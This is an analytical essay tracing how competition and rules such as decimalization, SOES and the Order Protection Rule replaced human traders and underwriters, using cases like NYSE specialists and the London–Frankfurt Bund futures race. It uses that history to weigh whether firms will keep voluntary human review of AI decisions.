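# How competition displaced human traders and underwriters, and what that suggests for human review of AI decisions

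## The claim and the terms it needs

In the 1980s, people made most of the decisions to trade a share, approve a mortgage or insure a car. Over the following decades, software took over most of the trading and much of the lending and insurance, mostly without any legal requirement. The usual explanation is that firms that kept human traders and underwriters were slower, more expensive or less accurate than competitors that used software, and they lost business until they automated too.

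Many firms that let AI make decisions have a person check the results or give a person the power to overrule them. Where no law requires this, the firm can stop whenever it likes. Some argue that if competition removed human traders, it will also remove the people who check AI decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes that prediction for companies in general.

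Two parts of the argument are weaker than they sound. The law played a role in some cases, since some rules gave automated firms an advantage and a few required automation. Also, the people who lost their jobs mostly made the decisions themselves, whereas the forecast is about people who check a machine's decisions.

### What a market maker does

Someone who wants to sell 500 shares at eleven in the morning will rarely find another investor who wants to buy exactly 500 at that moment. A market maker can buy them instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, defines a market maker in *Market Maker* (2000) as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. The firm quotes two prices, a bid at which it will buy and a slightly higher ask at which it will sell. The difference between the best bid and the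 best ask is the spread.

Suppose the bid is $20.00 and the ask $20.05. An investor sells 500 shares to the market maker and receives $10,000. A few minutes later another investor buys 500 shares and pays $10,025. The market maker has earned $25 and holds no shares. Suppose instead that bad news arrives between the two trades, and the market maker can resell the shares only at $19.90. It gets $9,950 and loses $50, as much as it would earn from two pairs of trades like the first.

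The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, describes the spread in *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998) as the market maker's compensation for "effort and risk". In the example, the effort is quoting, recording and settling every trade, and the risk is that news makes the quote wrong before the market maker changes it. A rival that does this work more cheaply can accept a narrower spread. If it quotes $20.01 and $20.04, it earns $15 on the same pair of trades, and each investor is $5 better off.

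### What an underwriter does

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. *Insurance Underwriters*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, describes the job as a balance. The insurer loses money on claims if its underwriters accept too much risk, and loses premiums if they approve too few applicants.

The balance is easy to calculate for a hypothetical loan. A lender offers $10,000 for a year at 10 percent interest and pays 4 percent to borrow the money. If the borrower repays, the lender makes $600. If the borrower defaults and repays nothing, the lender loses $10,400, so one default cancels the profit on about seventeen good loans. For a borrower whose probability of default is p, the expected profit is 600 − 11,000p dollars, which is zero when p is about 5.5 percent. The underwriter has to tell the applicants below that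 threshold from those above it.

Making the decision also costs money. If a person's work on the file costs $200 per loan, the break-even probability of default falls to about 3.6 percent. If software does the same work for $20, it is about 5.3 percent, so the lender using software can profitably serve people whom the other lender has to refuse. In the same formula, each percentage point that greater accuracy takes off the default rate is worth $110 per loan. An insurance policy works in much the same way, with premiums in place of interest and claims in place of defaults.

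### How the pressure reaches a firm

Three advantages of machines recur in the cases: a lower cost per decision, speed, and better prediction.

A rival with lower costs can draw customers away from a firm by offering a better price. A firm can also automate to cut its own costs before any customer has left. On Nasdaq, a stock market that ran on computers and telephones instead of a trading floor, trading volume surged from the autumn of 1982, and routine small orders became a growing burden on market makers. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned Nasdaq, responded with the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which filled small orders automatically at the best quoted price. Participation was voluntary at first, and its attraction, according to the GAO, was a lower processing cost.

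Speed affects which market makers receive order flow, the stream of customer orders that brokers send out. The SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013) explains that an investor's order goes to a broker, who picks the exchange or market maker that will fill it. Brokers have a duty to seek the best execution reasonably available, considering price, speed and the likelihood of completing the trade. They periodically assess this across all their customers' orders together, so a slow market maker can lose many of a broker's orders at once, although the guide notes that no SEC regulation sets a time within which a trade must happen. Slowness also causes losses directly, because a faster trader can accept a quote at the old price before a person updates it.

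The same pressure is weaker in lending. An applicant who has one approval today may not wait a week for a second, but a week is long enough for a person to read the file.

The accuracy of a firm's predictions affects it mainly through losses from defaults or claims, which arrive months or years after the decision. By then, better-informed rivals may have taken the good customers and left the less accurate firm with the rest, a process called adverse selection. In the meantime, that firm can look healthy and may even be growing.

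These pressures usually come together. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told bankers that the benefits of scoring models included control over risk selection, management of credit losses, faster loan approval and higher profits. A bank that bought a scoring model got all of these at once, so its decision to buy is weak evidence about which of them mattered.

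### Required, rewarded or permitted

Legal pressure to automate comes in three degrees. A law can require automation, reward it by giving automated firms an advantage, or merely permit it.

SOES moved from the weakest degree to the strongest. During the crash of October 1987, many Nasdaq dealers stopped answering their phones, according to a presidential commission's findings cited by the Los Angeles Times (1995). Market makers also withdrew from SOES, and small investors had trouble trading. In June 1988 the SEC approved a rule that required every market maker in Nasdaq's larger stocks to participate. This was a mandate in the sense of a legal duty to automate, but it covered only the execution of small trades, which a computer now handled. Market makers still chose their own quotes.

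Day-trading firms soon noticed that they could trade on those quotes faster than the market makers could react. By September 1995 these firms accounted for about 83 percent of the shares traded through the system, which NASD had built for small investors. According to the GAO, their advantage shrank over time, partly because market makers improved their own software. So a duty to automate executing trades created competitive pressure to automate the step before it. The episode is limited evidence, because SOES generally handled less than a tenth of Nasdaq's volume, and the GAO judged that none of the studies it reviewed had separated the effects of SOES from those of other changes in the market.

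A mandate can require lenders to use an algorithm and also limit how far they may rely on it, as US mortgage rules do. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US housing department (HUD), insures home loans against default. Under HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, lenders must run nearly every new FHA loan through a scoring algorithm. "Accept" generally means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, and "Refer" means that a human underwriter must take the case. But the lender may not approve or refuse anyone on the score alone.

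The clearest case of a reward is Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005. It requires trading venues to have procedures against trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than a protected quotation displayed at another venue. To be protected, a quotation must be "immediately and automatically accessible". In a 2016 interpretation, the SEC explicitly contrasted "automated" quotations with "manual" ones. Traders on an exchange floor could still quote by hand, but other markets could then trade at worse prices than theirs. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* concludes that the rule "arguably encouraged" automation, because traders could ignore a market that took more than a second to respond.

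"Arguably" is warranted because the same history cites Catherine Kinney, president of the New York Stock Exchange in the mid-2000s, who recalled that the exchange knew before the rule that its human system could not handle the volume it needed to compete. The existence of a legal reward therefore does not prove that it caused the change. The reward may also be temporary, because in June 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule. The proposal's fact sheet, *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026), calls today's markets "highly competitive, interconnected, and automated". The rule was still in force in mid-August, according to *Order protection rule* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations.

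Lenders get a smaller reward for using statistical scoring in consumer credit. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the American law against discrimination in lending. The Federal Reserve (2010) testified that a lender with a statistically validated scoring system may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, while one that relies on personal judgment may consider age only in limited ways. To count as validated, a system must be based on data about both creditworthy and uncreditworthy borrowers, and the lender must revalidate it periodically.

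Otherwise Regulation B merely permits automation. Its official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the regulation to every method of evaluating credit, whether by judgment or by score. This permission does little to explain when lenders adopted scoring. Scoring became common in mortgages only in the ten years or so before the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), several decades after lenders began using scores for some kinds of consumer credit.

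### Deciders and reviewers

A human decider makes the decision. A human reviewer can accept or overrule a decision that a machine has made or proposed. The review is voluntary if the firm chose it. A legal requirement for review, such as the one the European Union's AI Act sets for high-risk systems, is a mandate to keep a human, and competitors cannot lawfully gain by leaving the human out.

A firm pays for either a human decider or the machine, but a reviewer is an extra cost on top of the machine and has to save at least that much by catching errors. Suppose the lender above uses software to approve loans and has a person spend fifteen minutes reviewing each approval, at a cost of $15. Each default the reviewer prevents saves $10,400, so the review pays for itself if it stops one default in about 690 loans, though each good loan wrongly refused costs $600. The firm could rationally keep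 that reviewer long after it had stopped employing human deciders. A market maker that earns $25 on a pair of trades could not afford the same check on each trade, and the price would have moved before the check was finished.

Reviewers may not catch errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewing weakens the abilities it depends on. They say that people who approve a long run of requests stop paying close attention, tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and lose skills they no longer practise. This is a position paper about AI agents that draws on research from several other fields, so it gives a reason to doubt reviewers in lending or insurance but doesn't measure how well they perform.

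*Humanwashing* (2026) reports a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of decision systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was already better than the people and improved it where it was not. If that pattern carries over to firms, a lender whose software outperforms its staff may make worse decisions by letting the staff intervene, even before counting the cost of employing them.

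Human review also varies in strength. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate results. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that in-the-loop approval is the default today, and many expected a move to monitoring. A firm that makes this move still has human review, but less of it, so anyone predicting that review will disappear should specify which kind.

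Some jobs already fall between deciding and reviewing. An American insurance underwriter today enters an applicant's details into a program, gets a recommendation on coverage and premium, and then decides. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, underwriters typically rely on the recommendation for car insurance but do more of their own analysis for complex lines such as workers' compensation. The bureau expects automation to reduce the need for underwriters slowly, with jobs falling from 125,600 in 2025 to 120,800 in 2035.

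### What to ask of each case

We can test the forecast against nine cases, from the floor of the New York Stock Exchange to life insurance without a medical exam, by asking the same questions about each. What pressure led firms to replace people, and how did that pressure reach them? How long did the change take, counted from the day a working machine was available? Did the law require automation, reward it or only permit it, and did the change begin before or after the rule? Did decisions get better or worse, and for whom, given that a more accurate lending decision can mean an applicant is refused? Where humans stayed, did the firm keep them because they were worth what they cost, or because a rule required it?

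## New York Stock Exchange specialists, from the 1990s to 2026

For much of the 1990s, more than 90 percent of trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) took place on the exchange, where each stock had a specialist, the single market maker assigned to it. By mid-2008 the exchange handled about a quarter of the trades in the stocks it listed, computers executed most of those trades, and the exchange was about to abolish the specialist's job. No law required this, though several rules made the job harder to keep.

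### How a specialist handled an order

Specialists worked on the trading floor for independent firms. In a filing published by the SEC (2008), the exchange said their job had historically been to execute every incoming order, run the floor auctions and keep an orderly market in their assigned stocks.

Suppose that in 1995 the best bid for a stock is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.25, and a broker sends an order to buy 400 shares at the market price. The order travels electronically to the specialist, who announces it to nearby floor brokers with orders from their own customers. One of them offers to sell at $20.125. The buyer saves 12.5 cents a share, or $50, and a clerk types in the trade. If nobody offers a better price, the buyer pays $20.25, either to an investor whose sell order is waiting in the specialist's book or to the specialist.

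Pastina and Labovitz (2017) explain in *The Hybrid Market* that the exchange thought every order deserved this chance of a better price. Both are former NYSE officials, and Pastina helped design the system that later took most orders out of the auction.

Exchange rules required specialists to risk their own firms' money to keep trading orderly, as far as practicable, for instance by buying when sellers outnumbered buyers. Specialists also had to let public orders trade with each other without undue interference.

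The specialist's main privilege was seeing each order before other traders did. Suppose an investor has left an order in the book to sell 1,000 shares at $20.25, and a large buy order arrives. If the buyer seems to have no special knowledge, the specialist can expect to profit from selling to that buyer, and can take the sale from the investor by offering a slightly lower price. If the buyer seems to know of good news, the specialist can stand aside and let the investor sell too cheaply. The investor is left with the trades that the better-informed specialist declined, which is called adverse selection. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) cites researchers who likened such waiting orders to free options that outsiders gave to the floor.

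But the floor also had a way to reduce adverse selection. The same people traded with each other every day, so if a broker hid bad news from a specialist, the specialist could later punish the broker with worse prices or less information. Hendershott and Moulton describe a test of this idea by Battalio, Ellul and Jennings, who looked at stocks that the NYSE had moved to a different part of the floor, which broke up the working relationships among the people who traded them. Trading costs rose before a move, stayed higher just after it, and took three months to fall back to their old level. So the relationships had some value to investors, although floor traders could also use their position against anyone who wasn't on the floor.

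### How much business the floor lost

The floor lost business as electronic orders replaced trading by specialists and floor brokers within the NYSE, and as other markets took trading away from the NYSE as a whole. Hendershott and Moulton collected the figures for floor trading. The figures for the exchange as a whole come from Institutional Investor, a finance magazine that covered the decline in 2007, and from the SEC Historical Society.

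| Date | Floor's share of NYSE volume | NYSE's share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 70% | above 90% for much of the decade |
| 1997 | 55% | |
| Early 1999 | over 50% | |
| 2005 | | 82% at its highest |
| June 2006 | slightly over 20% | |
| Mid-2007 | under 10% | just under 50% |
| August 2007 | | 45.8% |
| Mid-2008 | | about 25% |

Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate that the floor took part in about 60 percent of all trading in NYSE-listed stocks at the start of the 1990s and less than 5 percent by mid-2007. The exchange's final drop may look steeper than it was, because the August 2007 figure is a share of volume and the mid-2008 figure is a share of trades.

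### From sixteenths of a dollar to cents

American share prices used to move in eighths, and later sixteenths, of a dollar. In 2000 the SEC ordered the markets to quote in cents. This change, known as decimalization, ended 200 years of tradition, according to Pastina and Labovitz.

The tick, the smallest step between two prices, is also the narrowest possible spread between a bid and a higher ask. On 1,000 shares, a tick of a sixteenth of a dollar is worth $62.50 and a tick of one cent is worth $10. In a heavily traded stock, where competition pushes the spread down to one tick, a market maker could therefore lose 84 percent of the income from each paired purchase and sale if the tick fell from a sixteenth to a cent.

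Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares and resells them one tick higher, and handling the two trades costs $15 by hand or $1 with software. With a tick of a sixteenth of a dollar, the human market maker makes $47.50 and the automated one makes $61.50, so both stay in business. With a tick of a cent, the human market maker loses $5, while the automated one still makes $9.

The tick also determines how much more a trader must pay to buy ahead of others. If a specialist is bidding $20.00 for 1,000 shares, a rival who wants to buy first has to bid more. That used to cost at least an extra $62.50, and after the change it cost at least $10. A computer can beat the best bid by a cent in hundreds of stocks at once and withdraw those bids a moment later, which no clerk can match. The smaller tick also made it cheaper for specialists to step ahead of their own customers' orders, but they had to do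 it stock by stock.

The decimalization mandate covered only prices, but in practice it rewarded automation because it gave an advantage to whoever could handle many small trades cheaply. It took effect before the exchange's market share collapsed and several years before Regulation NMS.

### The public order book and the electronic rivals

In January 2002 the NYSE began selling a view of the waiting orders, which had been the specialist's other advantage. Its OpenBook service showed traders off the floor how many shares investors were offering or seeking at each price. The exchange refreshed the data every ten seconds at first, then every five, and from May 2006 as often as its systems allowed. OpenBook left out the orders that floor brokers held, so the people on the floor still knew more.

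Hendershott and Moulton date the noticeable decline in floor trading from about this time. A trader who can see the order book can split up a large order and time the pieces without a floor broker. Electronic orders did replace floor orders from 2002 onward, but OpenBook arrived so soon after cent pricing that the dates alone can't separate their effects.

The New York Stock Exchange had used computers to deliver small orders to specialists since 1976, but it did not introduce automatic execution until 2000, and then only with tight limits. Each order could be for no more than 1,099 shares and had to include a price and a special code. The customer then had to wait 30 seconds before using the service again. The exchange had this system for six years before allowing it to handle most orders.

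The exchange's ownership may help explain the delay. Until 2006 it belonged to its members, including those who made their living on the floor. Richard Grasso, its chief executive until September 2003, strongly supported the specialist system, according to the SEC Historical Society. His successor, John Thain, merged the exchange with Archipelago, an electronic rival, and turned it into a public company. After that, management answered to shareholders, who had no reason to protect specialists' income if doing so lost the exchange business.

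By then the rivals were well established. In the 1990s the SEC had authorized electronic communications networks, which match buyers and sellers by computer. Regulators had also removed rules that tied some stocks to a single exchange. In Europe, an electronic exchange in Frankfurt had already taken German bond futures from a London trading floor. Electronic markets in the United States executed orders within a second, while an average NYSE trade took 14 seconds.

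All-electronic systems were also cheaper. In 2007, Institutional Investor reported that they charged commissions of 2 cents a share or less, about half the charge for an order that needed human handling. The price difference affected specialists indirectly. Fund managers chose cheaper brokers, who sent the orders to computers instead of to specialists.

### The Order Protection Rule and the Hybrid Market

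The SEC adopted the Order Protection Rule (Rule 611 of Regulation NMS) by three votes to two. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) gives the example of an exchange that displays an offer to sell a stock at $29.99. A second exchange may not sell the stock at $30.00 until someone has dealt with the better offer. The second exchange could ignore the $29.99 offer if a specialist had quoted it by hand.

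The rule also removed a protection for floor traders. Before it took effect, according to Institutional Investor, they had 30 seconds to match or beat a better price elsewhere. Electronic market makers had found NYSE-listed stocks practically off limits. Anthony Abenante, co-chief executive of the electronic broker Instinet, told the magazine that fast, automated trading could not have grown as it did while orders had to go to the floor.

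The NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, which it introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. The new system raised the limit for automatic execution from 1,099 shares to one million and dropped the 30-second wait. Automatic execution became the default, and a single order could trade at several prices in succession until it was filled. Specialists could run their own algorithms, which received information about incoming orders before other traders did.

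People still ran the opening and closing auctions. When a stock's price moved so fast that it left a set range, the system stopped automatic execution and returned the stock to the floor auction. At first, automatic execution was available 98.9 percent of the time, so stocks traded through the floor auction for about four minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day.

In 2008 the exchange asked the SEC for permission to replace the specialist with a designated market maker, which would not hold other people's orders or act as the broker of record for every trade. The market maker had to quote at the best national price, and it could file in advance a schedule of prices at which it would add more shares. In return it had more freedom to manage its own risk. This completed the change that Hybrid had begun, from a person who ran the market in a stock to a trading firm with some special duties in it.

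### Competition or regulation

Catherine Kinney recalled that the NYSE would have had to automate anyway, but the exchange's explanation at the time was less clear-cut. Hendershott and Moulton report that it gave three reasons for launching Hybrid: customers wanted to choose between speed and the chance of a better price, volume was growing, and the Order Protection Rule would protect only fast markets.

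Trading volume was a real problem for the exchange. Pastina and Labovitz report that it counted more than 45 million keystrokes by its clerks on a typical day, an average of two per second for each person, and seven or eight per second in active stocks. The exchange had permission for a new building, but management concluded that a bigger floor would cost too much and that no clerk could type 20 keystrokes per second. Many of the auctions were also pointless, because an investor who wanted 100 shares at the advertised price gained nothing by waiting. This account comes from people who built Hybrid and are proud of it, but the limit on typing speed existed regardless of the exchange's rules.

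The dates support Kinney on one of the two losses, the decline in the floor's share of NYSE volume. That share fell from 70 percent in 1990–91 to just over 20 percent in June 2006, before Hybrid's automatic execution began and before the Order Protection Rule's compliance date in March 2007. This drop was about 50 of the 60-odd percentage points the floor lost in all. Some traders may have prepared for the rule after its adoption in 2005, but the floor's share had been falling for over a decade by then.

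The exchange lost business to rivals mostly after the SEC adopted the rule. Its share was as high as 82 percent in 2005, below half three months after compliance began, and about 25 percent a year later. Joseph Ritchie, who ran a firm that sold trading algorithms, told Institutional Investor that "we saw a quick shift" when the rules took effect. The magazine concluded that Regulation NMS had accelerated competition that was already intense.

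However, the NYSE's loss of market share after 2005 only partly reflects the replacement of people. Nasdaq had no trading floor, yet electronic networks had taken much of its volume too, beginning in the mid-1990s. Part of what the NYSE lost was therefore the advantage of being the home market, which it would have risked losing even if it had been fully automated.

Trading floors also closed in countries where the American Order Protection Rule didn't apply, so the rule evidently wasn't necessary for floors to disappear. Pastina and Labovitz say that the London Stock Exchange's floor lasted two weeks after its market went electronic in 1986, and that every other major stock market has also closed its floor.

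On this evidence, the rule probably determined when the NYSE automated and how much business it lost while doing so, but the exchange would have replaced most of its human execution anyway. Competition displaced the human traders under conditions that regulators had changed three times in about seven years. The SEC's order to quote in cents cut the income from each trade, the end of exclusive trading let rivals in, and the Order Protection Rule removed the floor's 30-second grace period.

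### What Hybrid did to trading costs

Hybrid also let researchers test whether investors were better off with fewer people involved. Hendershott and Moulton paired each of 500 NYSE stocks with a Nasdaq stock of similar market value and share price. They compared how trading costs changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If the spread on NYSE stocks rose by two cents and the spread on their Nasdaq partners rose by one, they would attribute one cent to Hybrid and the other to changes affecting the whole market.

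The study needed a control group because almost half of the stocks switched at the beginning of December 2006 and another 40 percent in the last weeks of the year, so any shock that month could have been mistaken for an effect of Hybrid. The paired stocks were not very close matches, differing on average by about 62 percent on a combined measure of size and price. In a smaller sample of 200 pairs, the average difference was 7 percent, and the results pointed the same way.

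From the month before a stock switched to the month after, the floor's share of its trading fell from 15 to 11 percent. The published version, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton 2011), reports that the time to execute a market order fell from ten seconds to less than one. Spreads widened because of greater adverse selection, but prices became less noisy, which Hendershott and Moulton interpret as a gain in efficiency.

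The finding on noise differs from that of the 2007 draft, which found that short-lived volatility had risen. Both versions found that investors paid wider spreads and got faster trades. The draft also found that costs rose for all kinds of trades, including those made entirely on the floor, where the part of the spread due to adverse selection grew. It suggests that floor traders may have been cooperating less.

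It is harder to say whether costs rose because people did less of the trading. In the draft, Hendershott and Moulton used Hybrid as an instrument, an outside event that changes floor activity and so can be used to estimate its effect on costs. This works only if Hybrid affected costs through floor activity alone. But Hybrid also made trading at least ten times faster, and speed alone can widen spreads because market makers lose more on outdated quotes. The published version's title refers to automation and speed, which seem the safer explanation because the floor's share fell by only four points.

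Institutional investors were meanwhile paying less overall. In Institutional Investor's survey, the average cost of a trade in an NYSE-listed stock fell from 17.51 to 14.80 hundredths of a percent in the year to June 2007, or from $1,751 to $1,480 on a $1 million trade. This doesn't contradict the study, because the survey had no control group and covered trades on all markets, and commissions were falling throughout the period. An investor could pay a wider spread on the NYSE because of Hybrid and still save money because competition had cut other trading costs.

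### The floor closure of March 2020

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its floor because of COVID-19 and traded by computer alone. This was a better experiment than Hybrid in two respects. The exchange did not choose the date for commercial reasons, and trading was already fast before the floor closed, so a change in speed could not explain the results.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, again used difference-in-differences, this time comparing stocks that the closure affected with a control group. After the floor closed, spreads and pricing errors in the affected stocks increased relative to the controls. The floor reopened in stages, with brokers returning in May and designated market makers in mid-June. Because these two partial reopenings differed, the researchers could examine why the floor mattered. They suggest that people who meet in person pass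 on valuable information that algorithms don't have.

That explanation resembles the one in older research on the trading floor, where brokers and specialists who dealt with each other daily had reasons to be open. If it is correct, the remaining people add something even though software does nearly all the trading.

Three weeks after the closure, the chief economist of Nasdaq, which competes with the NYSE for listings, had already argued the opposite. *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020) compared the large companies in the S&P 500 index that were listed on each exchange. It found narrower spreads and smaller price swings around the auctions on Nasdaq throughout March, both before and after the floor closed, and concluded that a human trader with special advantages makes things worse for everyone else.

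Mackintosh asked which exchange had the better market, whereas Brogaard and colleagues later studied what happened to stocks when the floor traders left. Nasdaq could have had narrower spreads all along, perhaps because its large companies trade more heavily, and the NYSE could still have become worse without its floor. Mackintosh notes that heavily traded stocks tend to have narrower spreads.

His figures changed in mixed ways when the floor closed. Before the daily close of trading, Nasdaq's spreads were 13 percent lower than the NYSE's while the floor was open and 25 percent lower afterwards. The share of time the NYSE had the best quote in its own stocks fell from 36 to 28 percent. Those changes are what one would expect if the floor had been useful. But around the opening of trading, Nasdaq's advantage shrank from 48 to 38 percent, so the NYSE did relatively better without the floor.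 None of these comparisons controls for differences between the companies, and the period after the closure was short and unusually turbulent.

Mackintosh's stronger argument is that the market's design hides information from other investors. Only floor brokers could use the D Order, an order type that let them enter or cancel large orders just before the closing auction. This restriction also complicates the closure study, because closing the floor may remove a useful tool along with the people. Some of the damage in March 2020 could have come from suddenly removing staff from a market built around them, and a market designed to work without them might have avoided it.

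The worse trading conditions had little immediate effect on the exchange's business. Mackintosh found that in the last week of March, the NYSE lost only 0.2 percentage points more market share than Nasdaq did. An exchange deciding whether its floor is worth the expense might therefore see little of the floor's value in its own revenue, at least over a few days.

### What people on the floor do now

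Designated market makers now trade mostly by algorithm and use their own judgment mainly in auctions. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) explains that being on the floor lets them run auctions by hand when a price is especially hard to determine. Floor brokers handle customers' orders, and most of the business directed to both groups arrives around the opening and closing auctions.

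When a stock moves outside set limits, trading pauses for five minutes and the exchange then holds an auction to find a new price. The NYSE reported that after its market makers returned from remote work in January 2021, prices in these auctions were closer than before to the stocks' trading prices over the next two minutes. It credited the market makers' oversight and judgment for the improvement. But the exchange was promoting its own service, and its before-and-after comparison had no control group, even though volume and volatility were also changing that month.

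Pastina and Labovitz say that experienced people on the floor noticed that something looked wrong and acted during the financial crisis, the Flash Crash of 2010 (when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes), and dozens of episodes of malfunctioning algorithms. They don't estimate how much money this saved. They were also former officials of the exchange, so they had reasons to think well of its floor.

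This part of the case comes closest to voluntary human review. Nasdaq runs its market without a floor, so American law doesn't require one, yet the NYSE has kept people for unusual situations in the 18 years since it abolished the specialist. But a market maker who runs a difficult auction takes over a task that the exchange doesn't want to leave to software, and so is still deciding rather than reviewing. Software executes ordinary trades without a person approving each one. When people worked on every order, they limited how many orders the exchange could process. The people who remain work where trading pauses or gathers into a single auction, and where a few extra seconds matter little.

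Their survival is also weaker evidence of their value than it first appears. The exchange gives its floor brokers an order type that nobody else can use, which brings them business whether or not their judgment is better than a computer's. On the other hand, the NYSE has kept its floor open even though every other major stock exchange has closed its own and the pandemic gave the NYSE a convenient occasion to do the same.

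### The proposal to rescind the Order Protection Rule

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the trade-through rule. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argued that technology had made the rule unnecessary, because traders can now find and reach the best price without it, and brokers still have a duty to seek the best execution.

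The commission also blamed the rule for adding to the number of exchanges trading these stocks, which has risen from about eight in 2005 to 17 now. Brokers may not ignore a protected quote, so they effectively have to connect to any new exchange that displays one. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections, according to WilmerHale.

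The rule remains in force while the SEC considers more than 1,200 comment letters. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reported on 23 October that Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. Opponents include the advocacy group Better Markets, which asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, and five senators, who wrote that repeal would raise costs for small investors. Citadel Securities, a large electronic market maker, would rather keep the rule for bigger exchanges. It suggested protecting an exchange's quotes only if the exchange meets a minimum trading volume, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*.

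Rescission would remove the legal advantage that this rule has given automated quotes over manual ones. What happens afterward would be a poor test of whether that advantage was ever needed. Trading seems very likely to stay automated, but there are two possible explanations for that. Kinney may have been right that competition was enough, or the rule may have pushed the markets into building systems that nobody would now dismantle. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) points out that the connections between markets, which the SEC cites as proof that the rule is obsolete, grew partly because the rule required or encouraged them.

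The opposite result would be more informative. If exchanges began quoting by hand again and attracted a substantial volume of orders, that would be strong evidence that the rule had been keeping people out. Those exchanges would still face rivals that trade in a fraction of a second, and brokers who consider speed when deciding where to send orders. Part of the legal distinction might also remain, since SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, noted in its comment letter that many other rules still refer to protected quotations.

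Rescission could show more about the rule's effects on today's market. If brokers disconnect from small exchanges, as the SEC expects some to do, the number of remaining connections and the fees brokers pay will show how much of the present network exists because the law requires it. The SEC also examined odd lots, which are orders smaller than the standard trading unit, in high-priced stocks where the rule already does not apply. Such evidence can show how often computers trade at a worse price when the law allows it, but not what would have happened to a specialist in 2007 whose quotes still had legal protection.

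## German bond futures: the London floor against the Frankfurt screen

In the 1990s two exchanges offered nearly the same German bond futures contract, one on a trading floor in London and the other on computer screens run from Frankfurt. No law required traders to use one or the other. The London floor had about 65 percent of the business in January 1997 and less than 0.1 percent by October 1998. Of the nine cases, this is the closest to pure competition between people and machines, although the Frankfurt exchange had some help.

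A Bund future was an agreement to buy or sell the German government's long-term bonds, called Bunds, at a set price on a later date. Each contract covered DM 250,000 of bonds. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) introduced the contract in 1988 and traded it by open outcry, with voices and hand signals. Seventeen leading German banks then set up a rival exchange with no floor, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), as Cantillon and Yin (2008) recount in *Competition between Exchanges*. DTB launched an almost identical Bund future in November 1990. In 1998, DTB merged with a Swiss exchange and became Eurex.

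### How the floor and the screen filled an order

To trade on a floor like LIFFE's, a customer phoned a broker, who wrote out a ticket and sent the order to a booth beside the pit. A clerk there prepared another ticket and carried it to a floor trader, who shouted the order until someone took the other side (Sarkar and Tozzi, *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges*, 1998). Both traders recorded the deal by hand, and their records sometimes disagreed. On an electronic exchange, someone typed the order into a terminal and a central computer matched it with the best price available.

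Screen trading needed fewer people than floor trading. DTB calculated that the labour cost of trading a Bund future was two to three times higher in London. DTB had an interest in making London look expensive, but its fees were also lower. Buying and selling one contract cost $0.66 at DTB and about $1.50 at LIFFE.

The floor had advantages. Traders could see who was buying and guess what they would do next. Quotes on a screen stood until traders withdrew them, so they were more likely to go out of date than shouted quotes, which lasted only an instant. Firms that traded in large blocks complained that they paid more on DTB. Sarkar and Tozzi, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in January 1998, concluded that open outcry was still the best way to trade very active contracts. The Bund future, one of the most active in the world, left the floor that year.

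### Why the floor kept its lead

Traders prefer to go where other traders are. A fund selling 500 contracts in a busy pit may find enough buyers at or near the best price, but on a quiet screen it has to accept lower and lower bids to sell them all, a cost known as price impact. A new exchange can therefore charge lower fees and still be more expensive to use. Each trader who chooses the busier exchange also makes it more attractive to the next.

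DTB overcame this problem because its owners brought it business. Its first days of Bund trading were disappointing, and few firms other than German banks took part. In mid-1991 the leading banks agreed among themselves to act as market makers on the screen, and by mid-July DTB had almost 20 percent of the market. In November the banks committed to specific volumes. A trader told Cantillon and Yin that the banks "had a gun to their heads". A screen without such backers might have failed, however cheap it was.

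DTB's share then barely changed for five years. The figures below come from Cantillon and Yin; Sarkar and Tozzi; Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005); and Verity's *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (1998).

| Period | DTB's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 19% |
| 1992–96 | about 30% |
| 1997 | about 42% |
| March 1998 | about 70% |
| April 1998 | 81% |
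| July 1998 | over 95% |
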